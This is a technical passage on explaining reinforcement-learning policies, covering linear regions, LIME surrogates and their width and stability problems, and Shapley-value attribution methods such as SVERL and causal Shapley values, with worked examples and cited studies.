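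The weights change more often where the edges are closer together. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained ReLU policies with 32 to 192 hidden units on four locomotion tasks and counted the edges along the robots' paths. Along the path of the finished half-cheetah policy, the count rose by only about 50% during training, although they had expected finer regions to form where the policy spends its time. The edges there were about as dense as along paths of random actions, so the local weights are not noticeably more stable in familiar states.

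The distance from a state to the nearest edge is also easy to compute. For each hidden unit, one divides the size of its input before the ReLU by the length of that input's gradient. The smallest result is the distance. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) computed it for a network that recognises handwritten digits in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. The 10,000 test images each lay in a different region, at a median distance of 0.0006 from an edge. Training with an added penalty raised the median to 0.0092 without lowering the accuracy of 98%. This training changes the network, so it doesn't help explain an already trained policy.

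These counts measure how often the weights change, but not by how much. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that neighbouring regions almost always have different slopes, but the difference can be tiny when only one unit among hundreds switches. A large network can also behave simply. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) uses just two weights to describe the behaviour of a controller with 500 hidden units, in a system whose state is a single number. Checking whether a local explanation is stable requires comparing the gradients at nearby states rather than counting regions.

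Many networks also squash their commands into a fixed range, such as −1 to 1 with the tanh function. The exact local weights then apply to the value before squashing. If that value is 3, tanh multiplies every slope by about 0.01, so the gradients for all features are tiny when a command is near its limit. The same happens after a softmax when an action is nearly certain.

One way to keep local weights readable is to design the policy with only a few regions. *SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) trains eight linear controllers together with a linear router that picks one at each step. Its walker scored 4,224 with 1,872 parameters, of which 360 are active in any one decision. A reader can study the eight sets of weights and the rule for choosing among them, although each set still has the problems with units and duplicate features described above.

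### Weights on actions and effects on the return

A weight in a policy measures how a feature changes the command. The feature's effect on the return also depends on how the command changes later states and what those states are worth, so it can't be read directly from the weight.

Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a case where both quantities have exact formulas, the linear quadratic regulator. The next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the state and u the command, and each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. Over an unlimited time the best policy is linear, u = −Kx, with

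K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA.

The matrix M gives the future cost, which is xᵀMx when there is no noise. M solves an equation involving A, B, Q and R. The weights and the future cost therefore come from the same problem but are different quantities.

With a single feature, the two can even move in opposite directions. Let the next state be x + u and the penalty at each step be x² + ru², where r is the weight on the action u.

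| Price of pushing r | Weight on x | Future cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.62 | 1.62 |
| 100 | −0.10 | 10.51 |

When pushing is heavily penalized, the best policy corrects errors gently, so the weight on x is small. The errors then last longer and reduce the return more, so x matters more to the return even though its weight is smaller. The sign of the weight also doesn't show whether increasing x raises or lowers the return, since x = 1 and x = −1 call for opposite commands but reduce the return equally.

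A feature can also have zero weight and still affect the return, as the dry road does in the taxi example. One can measure this effect by explaining a Q-value instead of the command, if the Q-value is accurate, or by changing the feature in a simulator and observing the rewards as the policy continues to run.

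## Explaining one decision with a local surrogate model

A gradient gives a network's local weights exactly, but computing it requires access to the network's parameters. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) estimates local weights without that access by querying the policy at many states near the one in question and fitting a small linear model to its outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method for classifiers. One classifier in the paper separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

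### Fitting the surrogate

Applied to a policy, LIME takes six steps:

1. Choose a state s and an explained output F, such as an action's probability or a steering command.
2. Create n perturbed states z₁, …, zₙ by adding random noise to the features of s.
3. Query the policy at each perturbed state and record F(z_k).
4. Give each perturbed state a weight ω_k = exp(−D²/w²), where D is its distance from s and w is the width of the neighbourhood.
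5. Fit a linear model with coefficients β₀, …, β_d to the recorded outputs.
6. Read the coefficients as the attribution.

The fit minimises

Σ_k ω_k [F(z_k) − β₀ − Σ_i β_i z_{k,i}]² + Ω(β).

The first part is the surrogate's squared error, weighted most heavily near s. The second part, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K features, which they choose with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit by least squares. A list of K coefficients is easy to read, but a feature missing from it may have ranked K + 1.

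Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, applied LIME to a policy that divides a radar's time between scanning for new targets and tracking up to five known ones. The policy's state has 16 features: two coordinates and a tracking cost for each target, plus a penalty on tracking time. It outputs how many seconds to spend on each of the five targets. To explain each decision, they drew 10,000 perturbed states, with noise scaled to how much each feature varied while the trained policy ran. In the decisions they show, the time for a target depended most on that target's previous tracking cost and to a lesser extent on the other targets' costs.

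Adding noise to each feature independently creates states that could hardly occur, such as a distant target with a low tracking cost. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the tracking costs from the other features, and added noise only to those other features. They also ran each surrogate's commands in the simulator.

| Source of the commands | Average error against the policy | Score in the simulator | Time per explanation |
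|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | – | 43,900 | – |
| LIME | 2.27 | 40,100 | 0.42 s |
| LIME with predicted costs | 1.95 | 44,900 | 1.70 s |

The modified surrogate scored higher than the policy it was meant to imitate, so the score is a poor measure of fidelity. The errors also look large, since an error of 1.95, if it is in seconds like the commands, is most of the permitted range of 0 to 2.5.

Using only realistic samples also has a drawback. In the lane-marker example, adding independent noise to the position p and the marker m lets LIME recover the weights of policies A, B and C, which is impossible from logs of ordinary driving. If every perturbed state keeps m equal to p, the three policies again produce identical outputs, and a ridge penalty splits the weight between p and m whichever policy is queried.

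### The width of the neighbourhood

Suppose a policy pushes right with probability 1 when x is above 0 and with probability 0 otherwise, and we want to explain its decision at x = 0.5. For simplicity, let all samples have equal weight and come from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation w. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that, as the number of such samples grows, the surrogate's slope approaches the covariance of the feature and the output divided by the variance of the feature. Here the covariance is wφ(0.5/w), where φ is the standard normal density, and the variance is w², so the slope approaches φ(0.5/w)/w.

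| Width w | Samples on the other side of the switch | Fitted slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | 0.00001 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.19 | 0.62 |

At w = 0.1 the slope correctly indicates that small changes in x don't change the action, but a reader could easily conclude that the policy ignores x, which is the only variable it uses. At w = 0.5 the slope reflects a nearby switch in the action. It is largest at this width because the width equals the distance to the switch. At w = 2 the slope is the average trend over several units of x. It would be nearly the same for any state close to the switch, so it describes the policy in general more than this decision.

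Each slope is right for its own neighbourhood, and the choice among them depends on how large a change in x the reader cares about. *BayLIME* (2020) warns that a different width can reverse an explanation and that there is no effective way to find the best width. *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the choice as a matter of discussion. A reversal is easy to construct. If a command is 0 below x = 0, 1 from there to x = 2.5, and −2 above that, the fitted slope at x = 0.5 is +0.48 for w = 0.5 and −0.17 for w = 2.

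The slope also depends on the distance to the switch. With w = 0.1, the first policy's slope is 0.00001 at x = 0.5 and 2.4 at x = 0.1, although the policy pushes right with certainty in both states. With w = 2, the two slopes are 0.19 and 0.20. For outputs with a limited gradient, Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on how fast the explanation can change from state to state, and halving the width doubles that bound.

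Very narrow neighbourhoods can also make the fit degenerate. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) explained a wine classifier at several widths. Every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1, and the ranking of the features changed between 0.75, the default, and 100. LIME draws its samples independently of the width, then uses the width to weight them. When the width is small, almost all the weight falls on the explained state, which is a single point and cannot determine a slope.

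Their remedy, smoothed LIME, draws samples at the scale of the chosen width and weights them equally. They tested it on a logistic regression fitted to the Compas data on criminal reoffending, where the features that matter are known. LIME's explanations included 52% of these features, and smoothed LIME's included 100%. For a decision tree on the same data, the share rose only from 65% to 66%.

A tree's output is constant between the points where it switches value, so a surrogate fitted in a neighbourhood too narrow to include one will have zero slopes, however well we sample it. The same holds for a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. In such cases, explaining the difference between the Q-values of two actions is usually more informative, because that difference varies even where the output stays constant.

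### What a high R² covers

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the perturbed samples. The usual measure of this local fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the policy's output that the surrogate reproduces. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate fits no better than a constant.

In the switching example, widening the neighbourhood from w = 0.5 to w = 2 raises R² from 0.44 to 0.62 but makes the surrogate less accurate at the state it is supposed to explain. At that state, x = 0.5, the policy pushes right with probability 1, while the surrogate gives 0.84 at w = 0.5 and 0.60 at w = 2. Gaudel and colleagues found R² a good guide to the right width in their experiments because it peaked where the explanations recovered the most known features. For a policy with one abrupt switch, however, choosing the width by R² would select the widest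 neighbourhood available.

Even an R² of 1 measures fit only on the perturbed samples. The lane-keeping vehicle that steers harder beyond 1 metre has the command −p − v − 4 × max(0, p − 1). At p = 0.5, with a width of 0.1, almost every sample has p below 1, so the surrogate fits perfectly with a weight of −1 on p, and the R² does not reflect the extra term. The vehicle could reach p = 1.2 and v = 0 within seconds, and there the surrogate predicts −1.2, while the policy's command is −2.

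The samples can also differ from the states the policy visits. When noise is added to each of the radar's features independently, many samples combine distances and costs that rarely occur together, and a surrogate can have a high R² because it matches the policy on those samples. A more relevant test would compare the surrogate with the policy on recorded states near s, if the log contains enough of them.

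### Superpixels

For a policy with 28,224 pixel inputs, a surrogate with one coefficient per pixel would be unreadable and would take a huge number of queries to estimate. Ribeiro and colleagues instead divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and create each perturbed image by greying out a random selection of them. The surrogate has one feature per patch, equal to 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is greyed out.

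*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes LIME's default settings for images. The quickshift algorithm groups pixels into superpixels by colour and position. LIME then creates 1,000 images, keeping each superpixel with probability 1/2 and replacing each of the others with its average colour. The user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients in the surrogate model.

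Filling a superpixel with its average colour is a poor choice for many video games. If a paddle of one flat colour forms its own superpixel, filling it this way leaves the image unchanged, so the paddle's coefficient is zero even if the policy depends on it entirely. Filling with black avoids this problem for a white paddle but not for a black one.

The segmentation affects the coefficients too. Suppose a policy fires only when the whole of an enemy ship is visible, and the ship lies across p superpixels. With a wide neighbourhood, a superpixel's coefficient is twice the difference between the average output when it is present and the average output overall. The policy fires in 1 image out of 2^p overall, and in 1 out of 2^(p−1) when one given piece of the ship is present. Each piece therefore gets

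2 × (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1).

A ship inside one superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If the segmentation splits the same ship across four superpixels, each one gets 0.125 and may drop out of the top five. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed the formula on images of handwritten digits.

If the input is a stack of four frames, a superpixel can cover the same region in all four frames or in only one. Hiding a region in all four removes an object and its movement together, so the explanation cannot separate their effects. Using different superpixels for each frame can separate them, but this means estimating four times as many coefficients.

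### Why repeated runs disagree

Two runs of LIME on the same decision use different random samples and give different coefficients. The standard error of a coefficient measures this variation. For n equally weighted samples it is roughly

s / (w√n),

where s is the typical size of the error that the surrogate leaves. In the switching example with w = 0.5, s is 0.27, so the slope of 0.48 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 samples and 0.005 with 10,000. (The formula assumes errors of similar size everywhere. Here they are larger away from the centre, which raises both figures by nearly 30%.) Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries.

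More features require more samples, because the coefficients' squared errors add up and changes in the other features increase s. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a number of samples proportional to d ln(d/δ) is enough for d features, where δ is the accepted chance of missing the target accuracy and everything else stays fixed. With δ at 5%, going from the radar's 16 features to 28,224 pixels multiplies this number by about 4,000.

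Garreau and Mardaoui prove a much weaker guarantee for superpixels. The number of samples it requires grows as d⁷e^(4/w²), and at the default width of w = 0.25 the exponential factor alone exceeds 10²⁷. Such bounds give a number of samples that is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer in practice than their own bound suggests.

In experiments, repeated LIME runs still disagree seriously at ordinary sample sizes. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, explained a network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, or 600 inputs, which resemble a policy's stack of past observations. The researchers ran LIME 20 times on each of two patients, with 1,000 samples per run, and compared the top five features from each run using the Jaccard index. This index divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear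 in either, so two lists of five that share two features score 0.25. The average was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for the other.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found an index of about 0.4 for the top 20 superpixels of photographs, even with more than 2,000 samples. They attribute this to the samples' tiny weights. With 20 superpixels and a width of 0.25, an image that lacks half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so the penalty outweighs the errors and pulls every coefficient towards zero.

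This calculation measures distance by the number of missing superpixels. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, the software's default is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of ones and zeros. Under their formula, the same image has a weight of 0.50. A reported width therefore means little without its distance measure.

Findings also seem to conflict on whether narrow neighbourhoods make explanations less stable. *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that stability increases with the width, while Agarwal and colleagues find that explanations settle faster when the width is small. The difference probably comes from how the samples are drawn. Standard LIME, which *OptiLIME* uses, weights a fixed cloud of samples, so a narrow width gives most of them almost no weight. Agarwal and colleagues draw all their samples at the chosen width. When that width is small, a smooth output is nearly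 linear across the samples and s is small.

### Remedies and their costs

More samples reduce only the disagreement from random sampling. The width, the segmentation and the distance to a switch change the values the coefficients converge to, so an analyst has to repeat the explanation with other settings and at nearby states to see their effect. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey the many variants of LIME in *Which LIME should I trust?* and caution that the method's problems interact. For example, making an explanation more local can make it slower to compute.

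Zhou and colleagues' stabilised LIME, also called S-LIME but distinct from the smoothed version, chooses the number of samples automatically. It adds one feature at a time, testing at each step whether the best candidate would still beat the runner-up with fresh samples. If not, it draws more. With up to 100,000 samples, the index for the top five sepsis features rose to 1.0 for one patient and 0.78 for the other, but this took up to 100 times as many queries. When two features matter equally, the test may never reach a decision, so the method needs an upper limit on the number of samples.

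Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but it hides the error in the coefficients without reducing it. Running ten seeds and reporting the spread is more honest, but takes ten times as much computation.

Another option is to use a more flexible surrogate. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) replace the linear model with a decision tree, smoothing its sharp splits and then tuning them by gradient descent. They explained neural networks trained on eight tabular datasets, measuring fidelity by R² and stability by the average cosine similarity of explanations from repeated runs. A similarity of 1 means the coefficients always keep the same proportions.

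| Dataset | R², linear | R², smoothed tree | Stability, linear | Stability, smoothed tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The smoothed tree fitted better on seven of the eight datasets and was less stable on all eight. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the extra variation between runs can help in finding the most faithful explanation, but a user who runs the method once cannot tell which variant they got. A high stability score does not show that a surrogate fits well, since a method that returned the same list for every decision would score a perfect 1. On California Housing, repeated runs of the linear method agreed almost perfectly on a surrogate that missed 70% of the variation.

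For policies with discrete states, *STACHE* searches without a surrogate for the connected set of states around s in which the action stays the same, and for the smallest change to s that changes the action. On a discretised version of the switching example, it would find that the policy keeps pushing right until x reaches 0, which is more useful than any of the three slopes. In its experiments, competent policies had small regions for actions that need precision, such as picking up a passenger, and larger ones for general navigation. The answers are exact, but the number of neighbouring states to check grows quickly with the number of features.

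### From attributions to rules

In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) used LIME as one step in a search for a policy's mistakes. They trained DQN policies on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, recorded 600 episodes of each policy, and ran LIME on a selection of the recorded decisions. They then added up the results to give every feature a score for taking or avoiding each action.

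A rule-learning algorithm then built rules such as "do not go north if there is a wall to the north". The algorithm normally adds the condition that best separates the examples. Tappler and colleagues multiplied its measure of separation by the LIME score, which favours conditions on features that seem to matter to the policy. They kept rules with at least 90% accuracy and extended them by symmetries that a person had specified, so that a rule about north, for example, also became a rule about east, south and west. They then forced the policy to obey each extended set of rules. If the reward rose significantly, the policy had failed to apply its own rule in an equivalent situation.

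Between 5% and 16% of these tests revealed a weakness, depending on the environment. Combining the helpful rules raised the average reward in every environment, and raised it more than training for twice as long did.

| Environment | Original policy | Twice the training | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Fast highway | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
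| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

It is unclear how much of this is due to LIME. The symmetries add human knowledge that the policies lacked, and the experiments include no rules mined without the LIME scores. In three of the five driving tasks, randomly generated rules revealed weaknesses more often than the mined ones. When merging onto a highway, for example, the random rules revealed weaknesses in 24% of tests, compared with 16% for the mined rules.

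The rules also helped to explain a difference between two training methods. When Tappler and colleagues analysed the policies' games by hand, they noticed that policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly, chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into dangerous ones. Ghosts are safe to touch only while they are scared. On the small level, the DQN and PPO rules mentioned ghosts about equally often, but features that describe whether a ghost is scared appeared at a rate of 0.60 in the DQN rules and 0.21 in the PPO rules. A direct check would be to switch a nearby ghost from scared to dangerous and see whether the PPO policy still chases it.

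## Shapley values for actions, values and returns

Shapley values come from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a policy, one treats the state features as the players and the output being explained as the payoff. Unlike LIME's coefficients, Shapley values do not depend on the width of a neighbourhood.

### Joining orders and axioms

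The cart with two redundant tilt sensors, from the earlier example, pushes right with probability 0.9. Of this, 0.6 comes from at least one sensor detecting a lean, and 0.3 comes from the cart's position. If the features become known one at a time, and unknown features add nothing, each feature gets credit for the rise in probability when it becomes known.

| Joining order | Sensor A | Sensor B | Position |
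|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, position | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, position, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, A, position | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B, position, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Position, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Position, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. Sensor A ranked above the position on sufficiency and below it on comprehensiveness. The Shapley value averages over both kinds of comparison, because every feature joins first in some orders and last in others, and here sensor A and the position tie.

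With n features there are n! orders, but many of them give the same comparison. One can therefore sum over coalitions, which are sets of known features. If v(C) is the payoff when only the features in C are known, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over every coalition C without i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. Sensor A adds 0.6 to the empty coalition, which precedes it in 1/3 of the orders, and 0.6 to the position alone, which does so in 1/6. It adds nothing once B is known, so its value is 0.6 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 0.3.

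Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the payoff with all features known minus the payoff with none known. This is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two payoffs are the same weighted sum of their attributions. The attributions for Q(brake) − Q(go), for example, are those for Q(brake) minus those for Q(go).

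(Beechey and colleagues describe nullity as a consequence of the other three axioms. However, splitting the payoff equally among all features satisfies those three and still rewards a feature that does nothing.)

The proof takes v, the coalition function, as given. A network has no output for part of a state, so someone has to define v(C), and the axioms do not help. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a car that reads the direction and distance to its destination from a road sign and turns right. If we assume the car would turn at random without the direction, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance 0. If we assume it could also recognise the junction from the distance, each gets 0.25. Both assumptions fit everything the car does when it can read the whole sign.

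### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek introduced SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), a framework for choosing coalition functions for agents, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). Their 2025 paper extended it to explain behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Let p(s′ | s_C) be the share of time the policy spends in state s′, among visited states that match s on the features in C.

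- For behaviour, v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′). This is the average probability of action a over the matching states. For a continuous command, the average command takes its place.
- For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return from s if the agent acts on those averaged probabilities whenever it is in s and follows π everywhere else.
- For predictions, v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) V̂(s′), where V̂ is an estimate of the state value. The agent's behaviour stays the same, and only the information behind the estimate changes.

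Beechey and colleagues prove that the averaged policy has the smallest mean squared difference from π of all policies that use only the features in C. Qian and colleagues use the same behaviour function for the attributions that accompany their readable surrogates.

One of the example environments is a small grid. Squares 2, 3 and 4 form a column that leads north to the goal, and square 1 is just west of square 2. Every action gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. The agent starts in square 1 or 2 with equal probability. It moves east from square 1 and north from the others, so it spends 1/7 of its time in square 1 and 2/7 in each of the others. The two state features are the agent's coordinates, x and y.

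The table gives explanations of the agent's situation in square 1. The outcome values come from Beechey and colleagues, and the values in the other two columns are derived from their definitions.

| Known features | Probability of going east | Return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| x | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Attribution to x** | +0.76 | +4 | −1.19 |
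| **Attribution to y** | +0.10 | +2 | −0.52 |

The x coordinate raises the return because an agent that knows x goes east at once. But it lowers the predicted return because square 1 is the furthest from the goal, so anyone who learns that the agent is there should expect a lower return. A report that x has "an attribution of −1.19 for value" could easily lead a reader to think that the agent would do better without x.

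Knowing an additional feature can also worsen the agent's outcome. In square 2 the correct move is north, but an agent that knows only y cannot rule out being in square 1, where it should go east. The outcome attributions for square 2 are +0.33 for x and −0.17 for y.

The size of the outcome attributions depends on the convention for how long the coordinates are missing. With neither coordinate known, the agent in square 1 tries to go north six times on average before it goes east. Each attempt leaves it in place and reduces the return by 1, so the return drops from 6 to 0. If the coordinates were missing for only one step, the return would drop to 5.14, and the attributions would be 0.76 and 0.10 instead of 4 and 2. The trained agent never behaves in either way, so these numbers are better for comparing features than for predicting how much a broken sensor would reduce the return.

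### Why earlier uses fell short

In 2023 Beechey and colleagues called earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning "incorrect or incomplete". Researchers had mostly run SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley attributions, directly on a policy or a value function.

They object to explaining the value function because the calculation never lets the agent act differently when a feature is missing. They demonstrate this on a grid of four squares where north is always the best move. The Q-value of going north is 8 in both bottom squares and 9 in both top squares. In square 1, y gets a Shapley value of −0.5, because knowing the row lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. Yet the agent goes north and earns 8 whether or not it knows y, so y contributes nothing to its performance.

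The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. A perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the value is 0 in every position and every square gets a value attribution of 0. In one position where the agent has to block a line or lose, the outcome attributions correctly highlight the two marks that create the threat.

Explaining the policy is valid but incomplete. If both turns at a junction lead to the goal by equally short routes, a road sign can determine which way the car turns without affecting how far it travels. Some studies also averaged the numbers that label discrete actions, which makes no sense because action 2 is not the average of actions 1 and 3.

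The 2025 framework explains predictions with the same calculation as the value-function studies, except for how it removes features. Calling those studies "incorrect" is therefore too harsh if the word refers to their arithmetic. The mistake is to read the result as an explanation of why the agent acts or succeeds. Such mistakes are easy to make. In 2025 Beechey and colleagues corrected their earlier account of a taxi agent, in which they had accidentally swapped the contributions of x and y and given a plausible reason for the swapped result.

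Every feature's attributions for behaviour and for predictions average exactly zero over the distribution of states the policy visits, because each attribution measures a deviation from the average over that same distribution. These averages therefore can't summarise a feature's importance, since a feature can matter in every state and still average zero. For performance, the 2023 paper offers a global version, computed by hiding features in all states at once. In the grid with the column, it gives 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

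### Two ways to remove a feature

SVERL averages over visited states that match the known features. The main alternative keeps the known features and fills in the rest with values from randomly chosen visited states, even when the combination makes no sense. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls the results conditional and marginal Shapley values, respectively, and describes these as by far the most common approaches. Many authors call the marginal kind "interventional", although it changes only the model's inputs, not the world.

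The lane-marker example shows how much the attributions depend on this choice. The table gives the attributions for the command of −2.5, which policies A, B and C all output at p = 1, v = 0.5, m = 1. We assume that the velocity v varies independently of p and m, and that all three features average zero.

| Policy | Command | Independent replacement (p, v, m) | Conditioning on visited states (p, v, m) |
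|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2p − v | −2, −0.5, 0 | −1, −0.5, −1 |
| B | −p − v − m | −1, −0.5, −1 | −1, −0.5, −1 |
| C | −v − 2m | 0, −0.5, −2 | −1, −0.5, −1 |

Independent replacement recovers each policy's weights. To do so, it queries policy C at states that never occur in training, such as p = 1, m = −0.4, where the marker is 1.4 metres from where it should be.

Conditioning averages only over visited states. If only p = 1 is known, every matching state also has m = 1, so C's average command is −2. The average is also −2 if only m = 1 is known. Whichever feature is added first therefore gets −2 and the other gets 0, so each gets −1 when averaged over the two orders. p gets as much credit as m even though C does not use p. A and B get the same attributions because they give the same commands as C in every visited state.

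Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent replacement with a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output, however the real quantities they measure are related. Setting one input does not change the others, so to find its effect, one should set it and leave the others with their usual distribution. Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, conditioning gives the unused x₂ an attribution of 0.25. SHAP's designers had defined their method by conditioning and used independent replacement as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right method. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees, concluding that conditioning treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it with correlated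 features.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditioning because independent replacement creates impossible inputs, on which a neural network has not been trained and its output may be wild. They tested this with synthetic data in which 20 features normally move together. In rare outliers, the first five break the pattern. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. Independent replacement failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditioning made far fewer errors. The task favours conditioning, though, because the outliers are defined by broken correlations, and independent replacement also breaks correlations by mixing values from different examples.

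Frye and colleagues also see an advantage in giving the same explanation to models that act alike. They retrained a network that predicts income from census data so that it no longer depended directly on sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people, presumably because other features stood in for sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero under independent replacement but stayed much the same under conditioning. The zero would mislead someone checking for discrimination, because the predictions hardly changed.

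The same property is a drawback for the vehicle, because someone who wants to know whether it will follow a misplaced marker needs an explanation that separates A from C. Beechey and colleagues reply that an attribution of exactly zero is rarely meaningful, since trained networks use almost every input to some degree. But conditioning also hides the difference between a weight of −2 and a weight of −0.01, which is meaningful.

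*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between conditioning and independent replacement depends on the application, which fits these cases. Conditioning describes which information goes with an action in the training environment, while independent replacement describes how the policy's output depends on its inputs. Independent replacement is exact for linear policies but less reliable for neural networks, because it mixes their responses to plausible and absurd input changes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both methods, and other proofs show that attributions can satisfy completeness and still mislead.

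Users may not notice the difference. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each missing feature separately from its own distribution, which produces even more impossible inputs. How clear an explanation seems is therefore a poor guide to choosing a removal method.

### A robot arm and a lever

A third option, causal Shapley values, uses knowledge of which features cause which. It sets the known features directly, lets the features that depend on them respond, and leaves their causes unchanged. In the lane-marker example, moving the vehicle changes the marker reading, but repainting the marker does not move the vehicle. Policy A then gets −2, −0.5 and 0 for p, v and m, policy B gets −1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and policy C gets −1, −0.5 and −1. The three policies now have different attributions. Position gets credit under policy C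 because changing it would change the marker reading, which would change the command.

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared this method with kernel SHAP, a standard approximation that uses independent replacement. Their robot arm moves a lever from one angle to another. The policy receives eight features: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs one command for each joint and one to open or close the gripper. They trained the policy in two simulators, ran it on the real arm for 15 episodes and explained three moments, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever.

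Kernel SHAP generally gave more credit to the two distances, and the causal method gave more to the joint angles. While the arm pulled the lever, the distances received more than half of the total credit under kernel SHAP for three of the four commands. Like p and m in the lane-marker example, the joint angles and the distances carry much of the same information, in this case about the arm's position. The researchers had specified that the joint angles cause the distances, so the causal method passed credit from the distances back to the joint angles.

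The causal method gave the lever's angle the lowest attribution overall at the moment of grasping, although the arm needs the lever's position to grasp it. Remman and colleagues suspect that the angle lost credit to the features above it in the causal order. The software also required them to place the target angle in that order, although it neither causes nor depends on any other feature, and to treat the joints as causes of the gripper's opening.

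They conclude that causal knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition. But that intuition is about how the arm works, and the network may still rely on the distances. A more direct test would alter the distances fed to the network while keeping the joint angles fixed, then do the reverse, and compare how much its commands change. Three moments from one policy are also too few to show which method is generally better.

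### The cost of exact values

Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions. Cart-pole has 16 coalitions, the robot arm has 256, and a state with 16 features has 65,536. The Atari network has 28,224 inputs, so its number of coalitions has 8,497 digits. Computing the value of each coalition also requires averaging over states. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which they describe as close to the feasible limit. A single explanation in this game can involve up to 11 billion terms.

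The simplest approximation randomly samples the order in which features join and averages the feature's gains. Sensor A's gain is 0.6 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, so 100 random orders give a standard error of 0.03, and 10,000 give 0.003. For outcomes, each gain is the difference between two expected returns, and estimating them requires running the agent many times.

Kernel SHAP estimates all the features' values together. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, with a 1 for each known feature and a 0 for each unknown one. The weight of a coalition C is

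(n − 1) / [K × |C| × (n − |C|)],

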